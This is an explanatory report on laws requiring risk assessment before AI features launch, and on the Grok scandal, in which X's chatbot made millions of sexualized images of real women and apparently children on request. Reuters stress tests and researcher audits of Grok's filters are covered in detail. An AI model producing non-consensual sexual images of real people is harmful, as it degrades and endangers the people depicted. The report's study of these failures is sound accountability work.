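| EU AI Act, ban on nudification | Providers of any size offering the system in the EU | Have adequate safeguards if the system could foreseeably make such images | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
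| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search engines | Assess the impact of any significant change | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| US federal law | Nobody in general | No general duty | Depends on the claim |

### The EU's largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to society. These include illegal content, gender-based violence, damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and harm to elections, public security, public health, children or people's well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

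A yearly assessment could miss a feature that launches a month later. Article 34 therefore also requires an assessment before a company deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The DSA doesn't define "critical". An edit button under every photo on a huge network would surely qualify, but a new set of color filters presumably wouldn't. The company makes the first judgment on anything in between. It doesn't need permission to launch, but it must keep the documents behind its assessment for at least three years so investigators can later check what it knew.

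### TikTok Lite

The clearest use of this duty so far involved a rewards program, not generative AI. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok coins, which users give to creators. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, suspected that rewarding people for watching would make the app more addictive. It worried most about children, because it doubted that TikTok checked ages effectively.

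On April 17, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22, the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU while it investigated. TikTok replied that the rewards weren't available to anyone under 18 and that it limited the daily viewing tasks. Two days later, TikTok itself suspended the program.

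The case ended on August 5, which was 105 days after the proceedings opened. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards program from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made those promises legally binding.

TikTok had launched the app in only two EU countries, so a staged release doesn't postpone the duty to assess. The Commission began by asking for a document, which was much faster than proving that the rewards had harmed anyone. But it closed the case without ruling that TikTok had broken the law, and no court considered what makes an impact critical. The precedent is a clear warning to companies that have no assessment to show, but it gives little guidance on whether a poor one would break the law.

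### What the Commission considers a poor assessment

Two sets of preliminary findings from late 2026 give more guidance on the quality expected of assessments. Both concern the yearly assessments, but the same article of the law also governs assessments before a launch.

The first concerns TikTok's main feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on November 6, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce this risk.

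Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok acknowledged the danger of repeated viewing in its 2025 risk report, even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also covered social comparison and extended use: medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them. The report gave little information about what users saw after a first video, such as how often similar ones followed or whether they became more extreme.

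Isola also found that TikTok's evidence didn't match its main safeguard, which is software that breaks up runs of similar videos that are allowed individually. To support its lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals can't show whether the software works, because it deals with videos that break no rule. The photo editor's team would make the same mistake if it cited the number of fake nudes moderators had removed as evidence that the editor rarely makes them.

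The second set of findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some use AI-generated or altered footage to falsely suggest that public figures profited from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't properly assess how likely or severe the risk was, or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Among other things, the Commission wants Meta to use the best available evidence on those tactics, verify advertisers and make it easier to report large numbers of suspected scams.

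The Commission expects a company not only to name and rate a risk but also to examine how its own design adds to that risk, and to update the analysis as people find new ways to misuse the product.

Neither set of findings is final. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. TikTok disputes the findings against it (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). It had called earlier findings about addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless", Stokel-Walker reported in February (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

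### The EU's ban on nudification

The DSA requires companies to manage risks, but it doesn't ban any particular kind of generator. The EU's AI Act has banned one kind since December 2, 2026. The ban came in a package of amendments that mostly simplified the Act or postponed parts of it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's original proposal from November 2025 contained no such ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, about two months after the Grok scandal.

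Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's two new provisions. Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given explicit and informed consent to that specific use. Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits the same acts for systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), subject to the "without right" defense in national law.

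The wording doesn't cover an obvious cartoon, because it isn't realistic, and it might not cover a picture of someone in a bikini if no intimate parts are visible. The bikini picture would still break the photo editor's own rule if she was wearing a coat in the original photo. A separate provision excludes alterations that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown, so a photographer can still use AI to fix the lighting in a nude portrait.

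Almost any capable image generator might produce a forbidden picture for a sufficiently persistent user, so a ban without further conditions could have covered nearly all of them. The Act therefore has a narrower test for providers, roughly the companies that develop a system and offer it under their own name. As the law firm Cooley explains, the ban applies to a provider in two cases. One is when making such material is the system's purpose, as with a nudify app. The other is when all of the following are true:

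- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works.
- Getting that outcome requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the misuse and to correct it once someone has observed or reported it.

Organizations that use somebody else's system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's rules for users don't cover purely personal activity, so a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image would be subject to national criminal law instead.

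Systems that were already on the market are not exempt. According to Cuatrecasas, the EU's AI Office has sole authority over AI systems built into very large platforms, so it would handle a case against the photo editor. National authorities handle most smaller services. People can complain to these authorities or go directly to court.

### Would the photo editor pass?

The original editor let anyone alter anyone's photo. Its purpose is ordinary editing, so the first case doesn't apply. In the second case, the company could hardly argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because the team's own list of harms began with a former partner making a fake nude, and the industry had seen what users did with Grok.

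Reproducibility is harder to judge. In the test that stopped the launch, four sexualized edits got through. Suppose all four showed nudity. A result is reproducible in the ordinary sense if a tester can get it again by resending the request. If a request worked once and then failed 300 times, the company could call the result a fluke. But that argument is weaker when a feature handles so many requests that even a rare success would produce such pictures every day. The team should repeat each successful attack many times and record how often it works.

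The condition about technical modification is easy to apply here, because the user only has to type a sentence. It is harder to apply to open-weight models, which people can download and change. Removing a safety filter might require deleting a line of code or retraining the model, and it is unclear from the wording which of these is significant.

The case would probably depend on the safeguards. To show that they prevent misuse, the company needs tests that resemble what abusers do, including repeated attempts, requests in other languages and uploading a costume separately. The company found no failures in 3,000 tests, but the safeguards could still fail thousands of times a day, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for reliability.

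The company also has to correct misuse that it observes or learns about. Its promise to remove a picture within an hour of a complaint helps, but the company has not corrected the problem if the same request still works the next day. An editor that was legal at launch could arguably become illegal if the company kept ignoring reports.

The revised editor, which works only on users' own photos and those of friends who have agreed, has a much better case. But a friend who agrees to ordinary edits hasn't consented to a nude one. The team could collect separate consent for sexual pictures, but blocking them all would be far simpler. A checkbox where the user promises that the friend agreed wouldn't be enough, because consent has to come from the person in the picture. Adult volunteers can give that consent for tests, so the ban doesn't stop the team from checking these safeguards.

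### Is the standard too vague?

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply it. The draft is open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies must therefore obey the ban for more than five weeks before the guidelines can be final. The guidelines will complement those on the AI Act's other bans, which Mondaq describes as non-binding because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. Even if the final version recommends particular tests, passing them may not protect a company in court.

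Critics can fairly object that fines this large shouldn't depend on words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably". A company can't tell from these words whether it needs 3,000 clean tests or 1.5 million. A large company can pay lawyers to make a good guess, but a small one may block every swimsuit image or stay out of the EU, and lawful users would lose out either way. Judges would also assess the safeguards after something had gone wrong, when almost any failure looks easy to prevent.

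The main reason to keep the standard open is that a company could meet a fixed number by writing easier test requests, or could meet it while failing completely on one risk, as China's pass rate allows. A failure rate that is tolerable for a tool with a thousand users could be terrible for one with a billion. Companies don't always want more detailed rules either. In an older British consultation, Meta asked for more flexibility, partly to align its UK measures with its EU ones.

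But an open standard also lets a company choose its own limit and keep it secret. Isola found that TikTok doesn't reveal in its report how many similar videos in a row it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A sensible compromise would be to standardize the method in the guidelines and leave the pass mark open. The guidelines could require repeated attempts, separate results for each language and a record of how the company dealt with every serious failure. Regulators would still have to judge whether the results were good enough, but companies would know what evidence to collect.

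### The first day of the ban

Sites that exist to undress people in images are a much easier legal case than the photo editor, but may be harder to stop. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports an analysis by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, which found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of December 2. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

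Indicator also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed the result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent.

The test is good evidence that the sites were still operating, but one morning is too soon to judge the ban. It also couldn't establish a violation by itself, because the picture didn't show a real, identifiable person. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos or creating a legal exemption that would let testers use real pictures donated for the purpose.

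The fines may also be less severe than they sound. Jarovsky points out that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. A site with €2 million in annual turnover would face a fine of at most €140,000, and an operator outside the EU might not pay it.

Regulators can put more pressure on the companies that help people find nudification apps. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent these apps from spreading. Indicator had found that nudification sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying ads for the platform behind one of the sites.

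Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, would go further and require app stores, payment providers and web hosts to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. That total includes weak links, such as search records for pages that may never have contained a picture. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. Shultz and colleagues also want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Shultz co-wrote the Indicator article as well, so the two sources aren't entirely independent.

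### Significant changes in the UK

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them. Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient", and the service must assess the effects of any significant change before making it. Unlike the EU duty, the British duty has no minimum number of users. "Significant" also seems a lower threshold than the EU's "critical", so the British rule probably covers more launches.

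Ofcom counts new AI tools among the significant updates that companies must assess before release. In March 2026, it demanded that six large services tell it when they had carried out these assessments. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap and YouTube had agreed to notify it, while TikTok would do so only where required. Such notification goes beyond what the Act requires, so Ofcom might not learn of another company's new feature until users do.

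On October 6, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children before launching Instagram Instants in May (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). Instants, which lets people share content that disappears after someone views it, isn't a generative feature, but the legal question would be the same for one.

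Meta says it carried out a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before launching Instants, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. It also says that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding and has no public feed. If Meta did carry out the analysis, the dispute is probably about whether it was good enough, and Ofcom hasn't yet found it inadequate. Briefing the regulator doesn't protect a company from a later investigation.

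The investigation began about five months after the launch, so the duty to assess a feature before release doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will check the assessment by then. Enforcement can still improve later assessments. In January, Ofcom (2026) said that enforcement action had led Snapchat to improve its risk assessment. Ofcom's separate *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also covers risk assessments and was still open in October.

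### The United States

American law mostly deals with an unsafe feature after it has hurt someone. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that falsely advertises its photo editor as thoroughly tested would be an obvious target. A practice can also be unfair without any false claim if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

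A failure to test can be part of such a case. In 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without first testing its accuracy. False matches had led staff to wrongly accuse customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

Injured people can also sue under product liability law. In many states, a person who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the photo editor, that alternative might be the revised version. If the company considered that version and rejected it to increase use, its own records could help the person suing.

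Courts might not treat AI features as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for content that other people provide, but it is a poor fit for pictures made by a company's own generator.

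Some states have added narrower duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The law wouldn't cover the ordinary harms of a photo editor. The state's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which xAI is challenging in court, comes closest to the new EU rule.

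If a company offers the same editor in Europe and the United States, the risk assessment it writes for European regulators may become evidence in an American lawsuit. That gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague assessments, which the Commission now objects to.

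## What happened when Grok could undress people on X?

In December 2025, X launched a tool much like the first version of the photo editor. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo in someone else's post, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. Within two weeks it had posted millions of sexualized pictures. X then gradually restricted the tool, but people kept finding ways to make such pictures.

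Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. Both now belong to another Musk company, SpaceX.

### Warnings before the launch

People were asking Grok to undress women long before X added the editing tool. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a May 2025 report on the practice by the news site 404 Media. A complaint on X the next month got more than 27 million views.

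*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026, cites one person who worked with the image generator and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. That person had often seen such requests since the spring of 2025. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents.

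During the same months, xAI was deliberately moving into sexual content. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer that had changed, and staff who trained Grok had received a waiver warning that they would see such material. Musk was also promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent talking to the chatbot.

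Grok's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, gained a "spicy" mode. Virginia and Oregon allege that it could turn an existing photo of a person into a nude image or video (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Musk described a narrower rule in a post on January 14, 2026, under which Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" when adult content was switched on (quoted in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A company can reasonably offer that, but the tool then has to tell imaginary people from real ones, and a request that starts from somebody's photo strongly suggests that the person is real.

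According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as help with cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behavior, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell.

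Some of these sources are anonymous, and neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's detailed questions. The reporting is good evidence that employees foresaw the problem, but much weaker evidence of why managers went ahead.

### The wave of requests

On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The post may not explain the whole fourteenfold rise, because the editing tool was also new.

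Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1 for the research group AI Forensics. At least a quarter were requests for an image. Nearly all the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person mentioning Grok hadn't written the original post. Some teenagers had asked for innocent pictures of themselves, for instance as a ballerina, and men then replied asking Grok to put the teenagers in bikinis or sexual poses.

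Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges in a lawsuit that Grok answered strangers' requests with pictures of her in lingerie and without the hijab. She says that after she reported the pictures, X at first hid them only from her. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarizes her complaint, which no court has yet tested.

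### How many pictures?

Three groups estimated the scale, each with its own definition.

| Who counted | Sample | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images | January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
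| Center for Countering Digital Hate | The same 20,000 | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images that appear to show children | 101 images, or about 23,000 of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images | December 25–January 1 | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

The Times used one AI model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual. People then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample and used AI to help sort it. It counted a picture as sexualized if someone was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. These definitions don't require nudity, and the counts could not show whether the person had agreed.

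The CCDH's estimate for children has drawn the most attention. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. The 101 images were 0.5% of the sample, and applying that share to all the images Grok made in those 11 days gives 23,338. With only 101 images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture, which are harder to measure, would widen that range.

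The 23,000 figure is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the legal sense. US federal law generally requires the picture to show sexually explicit conduct, which can include a lascivious display of the genitals. British law is broader and covers indecent images. The CCDH could count a picture of a child in a swimsuit that met neither definition, though some of the 101 images may well have met both. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as CSAM, which the sample can't support. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people in the AI Forensics sample by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, a few of them apparently under five, but explicitly offered no legal assessment.

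Musk's denial doesn't settle the question either. He said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which could be true even if the CCDH classified all 101 images correctly.

The CCDH found that 29% of those 101 images were still on X on January 15, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

### Apologies and threats

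The first apparent admission was a January 2 post on Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported as a promise of urgent fixes. Grok also wrote a more detailed apology for a picture, made on December 28, of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked for that apology, and that xAI itself had been silent for days. A chatbot will apologize on request, so neither text is evidence that anyone at the company had investigated.

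Musk warned on January 3 that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning might deter people who fear losing their accounts, but it didn't cover pictures that were degrading but legal, and it didn't change what Grok could generate.

heise online's *X fails to intervene* reported that xAI and X had apparently taken no temporary measures to contain the problem, such as disabling the image generator. Delay was expensive. On the Times's estimate, Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so the six days between the post about lapses and the first restriction would account for roughly 1.2 million.

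The companies also had a business reason to keep the feature. X's head of product announced record engagement on January 6, though he didn't mention the images. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December.

### The paywall and the bikini rule

Overnight on January 8–9, X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Anyone else who asked for an edit got a reply with a link to subscribe. The number of images fell sharply.

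Critics accused X of charging for abuse by adding a paywall. A paywall is defensible because people are less likely to abuse a tool when the company has their payment details. But it only limits who can make requests, and X had applied it to just one of several ways to reach the generator. People could still undress someone using Grok's website, its standalone app or the Grok tab inside X. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit images.

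On January 14, X announced two further limits. The first stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and it applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Under the second, X would stop users from creating such images in countries where they were illegal, and xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

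Conger and colleagues found that the public account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to make sexual images in private, and the Post found that users in the United States could still make pictures of real people in revealing clothing in the app. A block by country allows such pictures wherever no law prohibits them, so a woman's protection depends on where the person editing her photo is.

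Thirty-five state attorneys general acknowledged in January that the measures appeared to have reduced the number of images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. They still asked xAI to show that the fixes worked, remove the images Grok had already made, act against the users responsible, and let people on X control whether others could edit their content.

### Did the restrictions work?

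Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot, rather than Grok's public account, in two rounds. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexual or humiliating edits, often adding that the person in the photo had not consented. The Irish Examiner published the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
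| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 17 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that they would use the picture to degrade someone. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so the requests were not technically hard to recognize.

The lower rate in the second round could be chance, given such small numbers, or it could reflect a change to Grok. xAI didn't say whether it had made one, and repeatedly answered Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". Grok called only seven of the 24 requests that produced no sexualized image inappropriate. In other cases it returned an error or a picture of somebody else.

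The best evidence on Grok's public account comes from Fontana and colleagues, who found an abuse rate of about 3%. They collected the conversations between February 19 and March 27, after all the announced restrictions. The rate stayed above zero throughout and exceeded 6% on one day.

That 3% isn't comparable with the CCDH's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user asked Grok to sexualize a real person and it complied, while the CCDH counted any sexualized picture. No matching sample exists from before the restrictions. Still, a rough comparison suggests the volume of images fell a lot. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image, while Grok made one in only 2.5% of the conversations collected in February and March.

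People may have moved to requests that X's block didn't cover. "Bikini" was among the most common words in the December requests that Bouchaud examined, and X's new rule used bikinis as its example. In the later sample, only 5.2% of the abusive conversations were categorized as replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, while 54.1% asked for a sexualized outfit, a broader category that covered bikinis as well as maid and bunny costumes. Users asked for clothes to be made more revealing in 60.4% of the conversations and removed in 42.2%. One conversation could include several of these requests. The categories overlap and the two samples differ too much to prove that requests shifted.

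The 1,526 abusive conversations came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the conversations. X could have noticeably reduced the abuse by suspending those nine accounts, without changing the model.

These figures also have weaknesses. A single person made the final judgment on each flagged conversation, to spare colleagues from seeing the pictures. The researchers also left out 1,436 conversations because they could no longer retrieve the images. If X had removed some of those images for breaking its rules, the true rate was higher.

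The problem continued after March. NBC News found dozens of new AI-made sexual images of real women posted on X over about a month in the spring. X said in April that it strictly prohibited using its tools to undress real people. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported explicit images and videos on Grok's website, which became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tried the tool shortly before the state sued in November, according to Popular AI.

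### Governments and courts

None of the proceedings in the table has yet produced a ruling on whether X or xAI broke the law.

| Who acted | What they did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Restored access within weeks |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on January 12 | Open, with a narrower scope |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation in January | No announced outcome |
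| European Commission | Opened a case on January 26 | Pending |
| French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris offices on February 3 | No announced outcome |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry in February | No announced outcome |
| Women depicted in Grok's images | Filed a proposed class action in California | Procedural rulings only |
| xAI | Sued to block Minnesota's nudification law | Lost a request for a temporary block |
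| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on November 23 | Newly filed |

The two countries that blocked Grok got the fastest result, but a block cuts off every user, including those who only wanted to check a fact. It also can't remove pictures that people elsewhere have made of those countries' citizens.

The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before doing so. The TikTok Lite case concerned the same duty. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised". The TikTok case ended in 105 days because TikTok gave up the feature, while the case against X, which kept its feature, is still pending after 313 days. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) notes that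 the Commission may accept commitments from X, or impose measures during the investigation if X doesn't change enough.

Vergnolle, who found that X's yearly risk reports never mentioned Grok, sees the case as a test of the whole law. She asks how the Commission will handle harms that people dispute if it can't enforce the law over sexual images of children. Her worry is reasonable, but the slow pace doesn't necessarily mean the case has failed. X has a right to answer the evidence, and a rushed decision might not survive in court.

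Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided on February 3 that xAI, which made the model, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. That left Ofcom pursuing only X, which distributes the images. Ofcom's researchers then tested Grok on X with their own accounts in February and March. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. By then it had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, a fault that had little to do with Grok and that X had fixed. Ofcom hasn't issued a provisional finding and plans another update before the end of the year.

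French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation. Branch (2026) contrasts their search with the US federal government's inaction in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*. The prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle links to.

Apple and Google could have acted faster than any court by removing X and Grok from their app stores. Three US senators asked them to do so in January, but neither did, and Grok rose into the top ten free apps on Apple's store.

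The American cases have at least produced some rulings, though the two described here don't concern who is to blame. A California judge let the women in the proposed class action keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

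TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that Minnesota's law took effect on August 1, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI, with the US Justice Department's support, asked a federal judge to suspend the law, but he refused in September. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes his reasoning that the law was a "direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. The law remains in force for now, but the ruling did not settle whether it is constitutional.

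Virginia and Oregon rely on ordinary consumer protection law. Both argue that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. Popular AI reports that the maximum penalty per willful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total penalties would depend on what the courts count as one violation.

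The company says in its defense that users broke its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Its spokesperson's statement, quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, adds that the company acted promptly and keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. Some users certainly tried to get around the filters, but the Reuters reporters didn't need to. One asked Grok for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini, told it that she hadn't been asked for permission, and got the picture.

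### What X's records could settle

This failure was common enough that a single tester with a clothed photo of a consenting colleague would almost certainly have found it within a morning. If Grok complied with 90% of requests to undress someone, as the former worker estimated, the chance of it refusing five in a row was one in 100,000.

Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at X or xAI ran that test. The companies may never have tried it, or they may have seen the result and launched anyway, which would be a very different kind of failure. Test results, launch approvals and any warnings safety staff sent to managers could show which happened, but those documents are internal. Ofcom has used its formal powers to collect a large amount of information from X, but it hasn't published the evidence.

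X also has the figures needed to judge the restrictions. It could count how many abusive requests Grok received and refused before and after each change, which outsiders can't work out from a sample. With xAI, it could find out how many images people made privately in the app, which researchers can't see.

Independent researchers have struggled to get even public data. Fontana and colleagues applied for access under EU law in late 2025 to study the risks of Grok, but X refused. They collected the conversations through ten accounts created for the study, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems. The researchers could count how many abusive pictures the nine most active users had obtained, but only X knows whether it suspended those users.

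## How do companies decide to withdraw a feature after an incident?

X kept Grok's image generator running throughout the scandal and gradually narrowed what it would do. A company in that position can also roll the feature back to an earlier version, pause it or end it permanently. Its choice depends partly on how severe the harm is and partly on what its engineers built before launch, because some of these responses take more than a few days to set up.

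### Five responses and what they require

| Response | What the company needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Filters or instructions that staff can change without retraining the model | Users may find wording that the patch doesn't cover |
| Restriction | Separate controls for each function, country and type of account | The harm may continue in another part of the product |
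| Rollback | A stored earlier version and enough computing power to run it | Faults fixed since then come back |
| Pause | A switch that covers every route to the feature | Lawful use stops too |
| Permanent end | The same switch, and a plan for users' saved work | A mistaken decision is hard to reverse |

A feature switch is usually a setting on the company's servers that the product checks before it handles a request. Staff can change it in seconds without an app update. The switch works only if the website, the app and every other route to the feature check the same setting, which is why the photo editor's launch conditions included a rehearsal. Features that run on the user's phone are slower to withdraw, because each phone has to install an update first unless the maker included a remote switch.

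To be able to roll back, the company has to store the old model along with its filters and hidden instructions, because nobody has tested the old model with the new filters.

Staff also need monitoring that shows how often the fault occurred before the incident, or they can't tell whether a patch has worked. A named person must be in charge, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A sensible arrangement lets the engineer on duty switch a feature off but requires a senior manager's approval to switch it back on.

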